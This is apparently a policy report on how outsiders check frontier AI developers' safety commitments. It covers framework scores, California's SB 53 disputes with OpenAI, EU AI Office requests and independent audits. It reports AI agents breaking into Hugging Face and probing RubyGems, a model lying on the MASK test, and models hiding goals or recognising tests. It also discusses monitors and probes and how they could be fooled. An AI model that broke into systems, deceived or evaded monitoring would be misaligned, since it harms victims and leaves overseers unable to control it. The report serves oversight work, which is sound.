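| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
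| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Governance offers the most room for such copying. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

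Other weaknesses were common to the whole industry. No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, or above 25% on defining how much risk it accepts. OpenAI, for instance, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as blocking 99% of attempts to bypass them. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

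The median covers only companies that published a framework. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the same promise in Seoul but published nothing. Scoring them as zero would lower the median from 18% to between 13% and 14%.

The scores are not compliance rates either. The researchers deliberately set a standard far above current practice, and a company could score 10% and still satisfy SB 53, which lets developers decide how strong their commitments are.

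Small differences between companies' scores mean little. If all criteria had equal weight, raising a company's score on one criterion from 25% to 50% would raise its total by about 0.4 percentage points, so three such changes would close the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two colleagues then reviewed the scores. This review can catch mistakes, but it does not show how often people scoring independently would agree.

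The choice of areas matters more. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic 33% to 29%, and G42, an Emirati company, would fall from third to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. They also took their criteria from an earlier proposal that one of them, Siméon Campos, co-wrote. Both facts are good reasons for a second team to repeat the work, though neither makes the scores wrong.

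### What a higher score rewards

Amazon had the highest score for security measures, 74%, because it described them over nearly three pages and named its encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". These scores compare the companies' descriptions, and a reader cannot tell from the documents whether xAI guards its models much worse than Amazon or just as well. A company could raise its score considerably by describing its security better without changing it, just as a website can improve its cookie notice and go on tracking visitors.

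The choice of documents can have the same effect. In this evaluation, Meta scored 21% to Google DeepMind's 20% because it made more explicit commitments to model risks and to monitor models after release. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considers safety research and reports on individual models, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Stelling and colleagues accept that their scores may be too low for a careful company that writes little, and too high for one that makes many commitments but doesn't keep them. They respond that they included only practices a company ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework as written describes inadequate risk management. They also argue that comparing companies shows what is feasible, since a company can hardly call a commitment impractical if a competitor has already made it. Because they published their reasons, readers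 can challenge scores they disagree with.

These are good arguments for using the scores to improve frameworks, but not for using them to rank companies by safety. The researchers write that only independent audits could distinguish a careful company from one that merely has good documents. Their best argument is that a specific promise gives outsiders something to check later. When xAI released its model Grok 4 without a report, readers could spot the failure only because xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

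Defenders also expect public scores to shame companies into improving. The evidence is mixed, because the highest-scoring company soon weakened its commitments.

### Frameworks that change

Anthropic's 34% score was for version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 the company replaced that version with version 3.0 and dropped its central commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. This account comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, published by the Midas Project, a watchdog that records changes to companies' safety policies.

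Any review becomes outdated in this way. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, publishes a broader index that also covers safety practices outside the frameworks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, includes evidence collected only up to 8 November, so it misses new models from Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers Anthropic's new policy. The reviewers still praised the company's framework as comparatively detailed, but urged it to restore its pause commitments and replace qualitative thresholds with numbers.

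Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has defended the change. Gallagher reports that he said the old version put enormous pressure on Anthropic to conclude that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other result could have forced a very costly slowdown. He did not believe the company had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure. If he is right about the pressure, a strict threshold makes a framework easier to check but gives the company a motive to bias the test results.

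Reviewers also have to choose which document to check. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, it is much thinner than the scaling policy and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues knew of it but scored the scaling policy because it was more comprehensive. That was sensible for judging Anthropic's plans, but a reviewer measuring compliance with SB 53 would have to use the compliance framework, which is also much harder to violate.

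Comparing documents with release dates can reveal other problems. xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. In it, the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and argued that the threshold did not apply to a model built for coding. The promise, the score and the release date were all public, so outsiders could identify a potential breach without internal records.

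A case involving Google was less clear. Google had promised to re-evaluate a model after a material increase in performance. On 12 February 2026 it updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations covered the update, then added that it had carried out more. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers that the updated mode was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That may be true, but the timing does not prove it. Readers also cannot check evaluations that Google has not published.

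### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53, California's AI safety law, in what could have become the law's first test. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and classed it as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. The group argued that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case a model deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports both sides.

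OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a general rule that the company does not deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The dispute is about what this means when the company's own staff use the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary written before the dispute, interpreted the text much as the Midas Project later did. It listed misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability, but added the word "probably".

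Most of the remaining evidence comes from the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model. The table sets out the argument.

| Step in the allegation | Public evidence | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity capability requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | The framework's wording | Only if the model can also work autonomously for long periods |
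| GPT-5.3-Codex has High capability | The system card | Treats it as High, as a precaution |
| Staff used the model on a large scale | The system card confirms internal use but not its scale | Not stated |
| The safeguards were inadequate | The system card describes monitoring after the event, which could not prevent harm | The framework did not require them |
| OpenAI therefore broke SB 53 | The law requires a large developer to follow its framework | "Confident" that it complies |

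OpenAI conceded in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could be read as requiring the safeguards for any model with High cybersecurity capability. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and promised to clarify this in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release.

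Even on OpenAI's reading, the company has to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and the judgement of its internal safety advisers. On cybersecurity, by contrast, it assumed that the model had High capability because it could not rule this out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have been necessary on either reading.

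The system card also contains evidence that points towards autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and saw it produce new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. This evidence is inconclusive, because a model can persist at a task that experts have set without pursuing a plan of its own. OpenAI also reported that its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment.

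The Midas Project has the stronger case on the text, since OpenAI accepted that a reader could understand the rule that way and did not amend the framework before the release. It is still only a potential violation, because it remains legally unclear what counts as a developer breaking its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how widely its staff used the model.

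The case also shows that checking published documents for breaches can give companies a reason to write less candid ones. OpenAI itself supplied the most damaging evidence when it admitted that its monitoring would not meet the standard for internal use. Without that admission, the Midas Project would have had a much weaker argument.

### Missing risk tiers and the state's response

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, which is easier to check. OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 in May. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI promised in the framework to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign each risk a tier from one to three. OpenAI then published system cards for a preview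 of GPT-5.6 in June, for GPT-5.6 itself in July and for GPT-6 Astra in September. None gave a tier for any of the four risks.

OpenAI again said that it was confident of its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its safety work and that the newer document showed how its practices matched legal requirements. It had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework, including one that put Astra in the highest category for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those evaluations could not provide the missing assessment.

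Anyone can confirm from the three system cards that the tiers are missing. Showing that OpenAI never assigned them is harder, because it may have done so internally. Having assigned them internally would be a weaker defence against a claim that OpenAI breached its duty under SB 53 to publish summaries of its risk assessments with each new model.

Officials have not publicly resolved either allegation. In February the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same misalignment safeguards. The state then opened a formal investigation of the break-in. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta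 Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that the office had subpoenaed OpenAI and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

On 16 November, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His office presents the suit as a response to cybersecurity incidents, so it is not a ruling on GPT-5.3-Codex or the missing tiers. But the state can demand records of who used a model, when they used it and what the monitoring found, which readers of a system card cannot see.

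## The EU AI Office's requests for information

The European Commission can also demand records that readers of a system card cannot see. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to request documents and information (Article 91 of the AI Act), evaluate models (Article 92), require corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Office began by requesting information under Article 91. These requests are easy to send, but the Office then has to find out whether the answers are true.

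### The power to ask

Under Article 91, the Office can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 already require a provider to draw up, plus any other information the Office needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. A provider's lawyers may reply for it, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

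The maximum fine for a false answer is 3% of worldwide turnover for a large developer, the same as for breaking a safety duty. A developer that lies to hide a breach therefore risks a second large fine, but only if the Office discovers the lie.

The first letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The term is also used in EU competition law, which Orrick's *The EU AI Act* uses as a guide to the Commission's new powers. In competition cases, a company may leave a simple request unanswered, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission requests the information by formal decision, the company has to answer, and the Commission can also fine it for not answering or for leaving information out.

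Article 91 obliges the provider to supply the information, whatever the letter's title. Accounts differ on what happens if a company does not reply. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reports that the Commission can fine a company simply for refusing. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission sends a second request and can fine a company that ignores that one too. The accounts are compatible if the law allows an immediate fine but the Commission prefers to warn the company first.

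The European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and has held them since the duties took effect in August 2025. It reserves its formal powers for cases where these talks are not enough, so even a simple request for information is an escalation.

### What the Office asked, and whom

Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August 2026, a Monday. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in an interview published on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, which supports Mätzler's date. Some later reports may have treated the requests as new because of a written statement by Virkkunen, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) covered on 1 September.

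More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The questions fell into two groups.

Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

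Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and the buildings that house them, to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

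Virkkunen did not name the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report of 14 October, identifies two of them as OpenAI and Anthropic. It says the Office wrote to both companies because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews linked the requests to incidents in which the two companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. But the topics Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring) match those she gave in August, so these requests were probably part of the same round.

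Nobody could calculate an unbiased compliance rate from the replies. The Office sent the copyright questions partly to companies that had already failed to publish something or to answer, so the recipients probably comply less often than other providers. It also left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them, so a company that received no letter may be complying well or may have told the Office about its problems in private.

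By early December the Commission had not announced any finding of a breach or any fine. But on 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

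*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Checking the answers

A researcher who asks the Ghent bookshop for her data can compare the reply with what she typed into its app. The AI Office has far stronger powers, but it usually starts with less information that it can check a reply against.

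| | Subject access request | AI Office request |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask | Anyone, about their own data | The Commission |
| What the asker knows beforehand | Data she supplied or saw the app send | Published documents, earlier talks and reports from outsiders |
| Who sees the answer | The person who asked, who may publish it | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Answers available for comparison | Potentially thousands | A few from frontier developers |
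| Penalty for a misleading answer | A data protection authority has to take up the case | The Commission can impose a fine itself |

Outsiders cannot correct a developer's answers because the answers are confidential. If a developer tells the Office that it gives evaluators "extensive" access, the evaluators never see the claim, so the Office has to ask them whether it is true.

The wording of a request also affects whether the answer reveals a breach. The hypothetical developer described earlier let its staff use a model on 3 March but did not test the model's ability to help make biological weapons until 20 March. If the Office asks only whether the model was tested before release, the developer can truthfully say yes. To answer a request for the dated access records and full test results, it would have to reveal the breach or falsify its reply.

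The Office can also ask about things it already knows. Suppose it has learned from other sources about five incidents at a company and asks for a complete list. The company lists twelve, including three of the five. If the company is equally likely to list any incident, whether or not the Office knew about it, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%, \qquad \text{estimated total} = \frac{12}{0.6} = 20.$$

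The company has therefore probably left out about eight incidents, two of which the Office can name. Five known incidents are too few for a precise estimate, and the estimated total of twenty may be too low, because the incidents that outsiders notice are often the ones a company is most likely to have recorded. The check works only if the company doesn't know which five incidents the Office has heard about, since a company is unlikely to omit an incident that has been in the newspapers.

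This makes confidential sources particularly valuable. In August the Office opened three channels, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes:

- Anyone can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises.
- Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain about the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), they can allege breaches of Articles 53 to 55, so their complaints can cover safety as well as documentation.
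- People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through a secure whistleblower tool.

PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must give their names in two of the three channels, and that the Office keeps case files for ten years after a case closes. A small company that depends on one developer's model may hesitate to complain under its name, even though the Office promises confidentiality.

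Each source covers a different part of a developer's answer. A company that builds on a model receives documentation from the developer and can tell when the model doesn't behave as described, but it knows nothing about models the developer uses only internally. An employee may know about those models, but the most useful witnesses mostly work in California and would have to rely on American law for protection against dismissal.

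Published documents can contradict a company's answer or make it more specific. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The Office can compare that admission with OpenAI's reply to its question about monitoring. A company's answers to other authorities could serve the same purpose. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. But American and European officials would have to be allowed to share what they receive, and a company can give both the same false answer.

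The Office can also test the model itself or have independent experts do so, according to a recital in the Official Journal of the European Union (2024). Its position has improved since the spring, when the Commission depended on companies' goodwill, as IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes. OpenAI offered access, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same for its Mythos model. Regnier said at the time that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its powers took effect in August. Testing can show what a model can do, but not when staff first used it or who approved its release.

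### Who reported the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of incident reporting because the victim noticed it independently. The duty to report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay" already applied in July, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. The table shows what is publicly known about who told whom.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed it | To whom | What they disclosed |
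|---|---|---|---|
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | Law enforcement, then the public | An autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and it did not know whose |
| Undated, but before the news was public, according to Commission officials | OpenAI | The Commission | The incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The public | Its own models were responsible |
| 31 July | Commission officials | Journalists | OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them privately |

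The dates of the two public announcements come from The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the officials' account comes from a Reuters report by Foo (2026).

Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from "a company blog post", as 高 reports. He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint contradicts the officials' statement that both providers had informed the Commission before their incidents became public, but the officials gave no dates. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, so the officials probably meant that OpenAI informed the Commission before its own announcement on 21 July.

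If the officials are right, Benifei was wrong about the blog post. He still had a point about the Commission's dependence on the company, because in both versions OpenAI told the EU whose models were responsible. To judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, the Office would need to know when the company first suspected its own models, which only OpenAI's records can show.

The case is also unusually favourable to the investigator. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that nearly all public knowledge of the incident comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Office could compare these records with OpenAI's account. A victim with less expertise might have noticed nothing, and an incident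 that stays inside a developer's own network has no outside victim to supply records.

Reporting of other incidents has been worse. On 11 September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission then confirmed it had received no formal incident report about this. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' allegation that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. OpenAI also filed no report when its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

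OpenAI therefore formally reported one of these three incidents. Its compliance rate is 33% if all three were "serious" and 100% if only the reported one was. Euractiv notes that the Act is unclear about the threshold and suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report narrowly. That is plausible, but the facts about RubyGems are disputed, so there could be an innocent explanation. In the same week, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster and disclosed several more incidents.

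As with other uses of unreleased models, it is unclear whether the Act covers every such break-in. The Act's exemption for research and testing does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports disagreement about how this applies to a model that escapes from a test environment and affects real systems. A company can argue that it never planned a real-world test, while critics can answer that the harm was real regardless. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches.

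*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. The difference may depend on which models are involved. DIGITAL SME points out that one of the OpenAI models in this incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale in Europe. If only an unreleased research model had broken in, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument for not reporting it, although the victim would have suffered the same damage.

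### Thirty-six people

The Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is roughly one person for each company that received a request in August. The comparison is only a rough guide, because lawyers and copyright specialists elsewhere in the Office can read many of the replies, while the 36 also have models to test. The Office can also draw on the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* indicates that the Commission is also hiring.

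The think tank Pour Demain considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the group recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has an interest in a high figure. But New York City's experience suggests that reviewing documents is harder than it looks. The city's department missed nearly all the potential violations that state auditors later found. Yet it had only about as many companies to review as the Office wrote to in August, and their documents were much simpler than a frontier developer's risk assessment. Extra staff alone would not have solved the department's problem, because it had not used the help already available to it.

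In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other organisations also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, for example about computing power and test results. Verifying computing power would also help establish which models the rules cover.

### Comparable answers and a seat inside the company

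Even truthful answers may be hard to compare, because each developer decides for itself how to test and what counts as safe. Martino Lena gives the example of a model that refuses a dangerous task during a test of its abilities. OpenAI counted such refusals by GPT-6 Astra as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. Another developer might count them as failures.

How refusals are counted can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model completes 45 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 20 and fails at 35. It scores 65% under OpenAI's rule, which counts refusals as successes, and 45% otherwise. The hypothetical developer had promised to add a filter at a score of 60%, so it would need the filter only under OpenAI's rule.

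Martino Lena proposes that the Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers have to make such judgements. Each developer would state what it chose at each point and why. The Office would not dictate the choice, but it could see which companies differ from the rest and ask them to explain. This improvement would take fairly little work, and much of the first version could come from documents that companies already publish. The answers would be easier to compare but no easier to verify, since a company could still describe one method and use another.

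Martino Lena also reports that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Staff on site could see a new model spread through the company on 3 March and ask where the biological test was. They might also come to see problems as the company does, particularly if they hoped to work there later. Most frontier laboratories are in the United States, and the Office's powers cover documents, evaluations and corrective measures but not a permanent presence, so the plan would probably need the companies' consent or a change in the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company a few days after reports that it had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Companies can, however, withdraw access that they grant voluntarily.

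## Testing models and auditing developers from the inside

Outsiders can test a model that is on sale by opening an account, sending it questions and recording the answers. The AI Office can also evaluate models under its own powers. But these tests show only how the model behaves. To learn what the developer did before release, someone has to read its records and question its staff.

### Testing a released model

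A tester starts with a claim the developer has published, for example that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. She might write 500 such requests and keep them secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. She sends them all with the same settings, and two people score the answers separately. She repeats the test after each update and records the date as well as the model's name, because a company can change a model, or the filter around it, without renaming the model.

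Suppose the model answers 20 of the 500 requests. If the developer's claim were true, she would expect about five answers, and the chance of getting 20 or more would be less than one in a million. She has refuted the claim, provided that her requests resemble the ones the developer had in mind. The developer will probably dispute that resemblance. It can say that her requests were harmless or that its 99% came from a different kind of test. She may have trouble replying, because public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a company's evaluation (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*).

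A perfect score is less conclusive. If the model refuses all 500 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, the rate at which it would pass by luck one time in twenty:

$$(1 - p)^{500} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.6\%$$

Even this limit covers only the kinds of request she thought of. Someone who wants to misuse the model will keep rewording a request until one version works.

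Outside tests are most useful when the developer has specified a test and a threshold in advance. xAI had set a limit on the MASK test, so a single score was enough to reveal a potential breach.

In August the White House declined to release the voluntary framework for evaluating models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Keeping test questions secret makes sense, since developers could train their models to answer them. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules used to judge the answers, because without them outsiders can't tell what a model has passed.

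### What passing a test leaves open

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that even a very large set of prompts cannot verify that a model has no hidden objectives, that it doesn't show the early signs of escaping human control, or that its most dangerous abilities stay below some limit.

Seth and Sankarapu's argument is simplest for hidden objectives, goals that a model pursues without revealing them. A model that conceals such a goal during a test gives the same answers as a model without one, so testers can't tell the two apart by their answers. Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several developers distinguished tests from real use.

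Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, makes the argument more exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden goal} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{no hidden goal} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{hidden goal})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no hidden goal})} \times \frac{P(\text{hidden goal})}{P(\text{no hidden goal})}$$

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. A model without one always passes her test, and a model with one passes 99% of the time because it hides the goal well. After a pass, her estimate should fall only to 9.9%. If a model with a hidden goal passed just half the time, her estimate should fall to about 5%. How much a pass should lower her estimate therefore depends on how well models can hide their goals, which investigators usually don't know.

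Seth and Sankarapu accept that testing is often adequate for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or on how a model handles unusual inputs, and for showing that a model has a particular ability.

That last concession supports the best reply to their paper, which is that a test can refute a claim even when it can't confirm it. If a developer says that its model cannot help make a biological weapon, one usable set of instructions from the model proves the claim wrong. Tests are therefore much better suited to enforcement, which requires only one such counterexample to show a breach, than to certification, which requires evidence about everything the model might do. But a test still needs a definite claim to refute, and no test could contradict a developer that promises only "appropriate" measures against deception.

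The paper also overstates what the laws demand. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws and policy documents, comparing the access that the required evidence assumes with the access independent evaluators normally get. For Article 55 of the AI Act, they judge that better access arrangements could close the gap. They put SB 53 in their worst category, but SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to publish a framework, follow it and report truthfully. It doesn't require anyone to prove that a model lacks hidden objectives. They also say that California dropped civil penalties when it replaced an earlier, vetoed bill with SB 53, although SB 53 has a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

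Seth and Sankarapu's argument is stronger when applied to developers' voluntary claims. If a company reports that it tested a model for hidden objectives and found none, a hurried official may read this as proof that the model has none. They want legal texts to state what such tests can establish, which would take little effort and prevent that mistake.

### Looking inside the model

They also want evaluators to examine the numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer, known as its activations. They propose three kinds of evidence:

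- A linear probe is a simple statistical program that reads the activations and predicts something about the answer, such as whether it is deceptive.
- Activation patching changes selected activations to see whether the behaviour changes too, which helps to show cause.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training shows whether the training produced the pattern that the probe detects.

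Some early results are promising. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. In another, teams competed to uncover a model's hidden objective, and those with tools for examining its internals did clearly better than a team without access to the data.

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, most of the probe's flags would be wrong if deception were rare. If one response in a set of 10,000 were deceptive, the probe would probably catch it but also flag about 100 honest ones, so only about 1% of its flags would be correct. As with a cookie crawler, someone would have to check each flag before accusing anyone.

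Seth and Sankarapu have designed a trial that two laboratories could carry out. The developer makes a claim of the form "the model reliably does X in situation Y" and supplies all three kinds of evidence. An independent verifier repeats the work in a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment where the verifier can run the model but not copy it. An independent body sets minimum scores beforehand, and the verifier must publish the outcome even if the evidence can't be reproduced.

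Seth and Sankarapu consider the simpler parts of the trial feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the full procedure is not feasible today for models with more than 405 billion, which probably include many of those that the frontier laws cover. A bigger problem is that the trial only covers claims that a set of test questions can settle, such as their example that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. "This model has no hidden objective" is hard to express in that form. The trial would therefore mostly add evidence for claims that ordinary tests already address reasonably well.

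A developer could also train a model so that its activations satisfy the probe while its behavior stays the same. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge this and hope three independent kinds of evidence will be harder to game than one. If the trial fails, they think governments should ask developers to substantiate narrower claims.

### Four levels of audit

Testing a model with prompts or probes cannot show who approved its release or when staff first used it. Brundage and colleagues propose finding out through "frontier AI auditing", in which outside experts with secure access to confidential information check a developer's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

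The proposal distinguishes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly covers a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
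| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

So no auditor today can rule out deception by a determined company. An audit at the first two levels can still find mistakes, vague promises and careless omissions, and it makes lying riskier because more people have to keep their accounts consistent.

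Auditors' access should increase with the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, committee papers and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for this, Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could summarise it for the auditors. If the audited company had built that system, it would be unclear whether the auditors could trust the summary. The board, the executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a shortened or redacted one.

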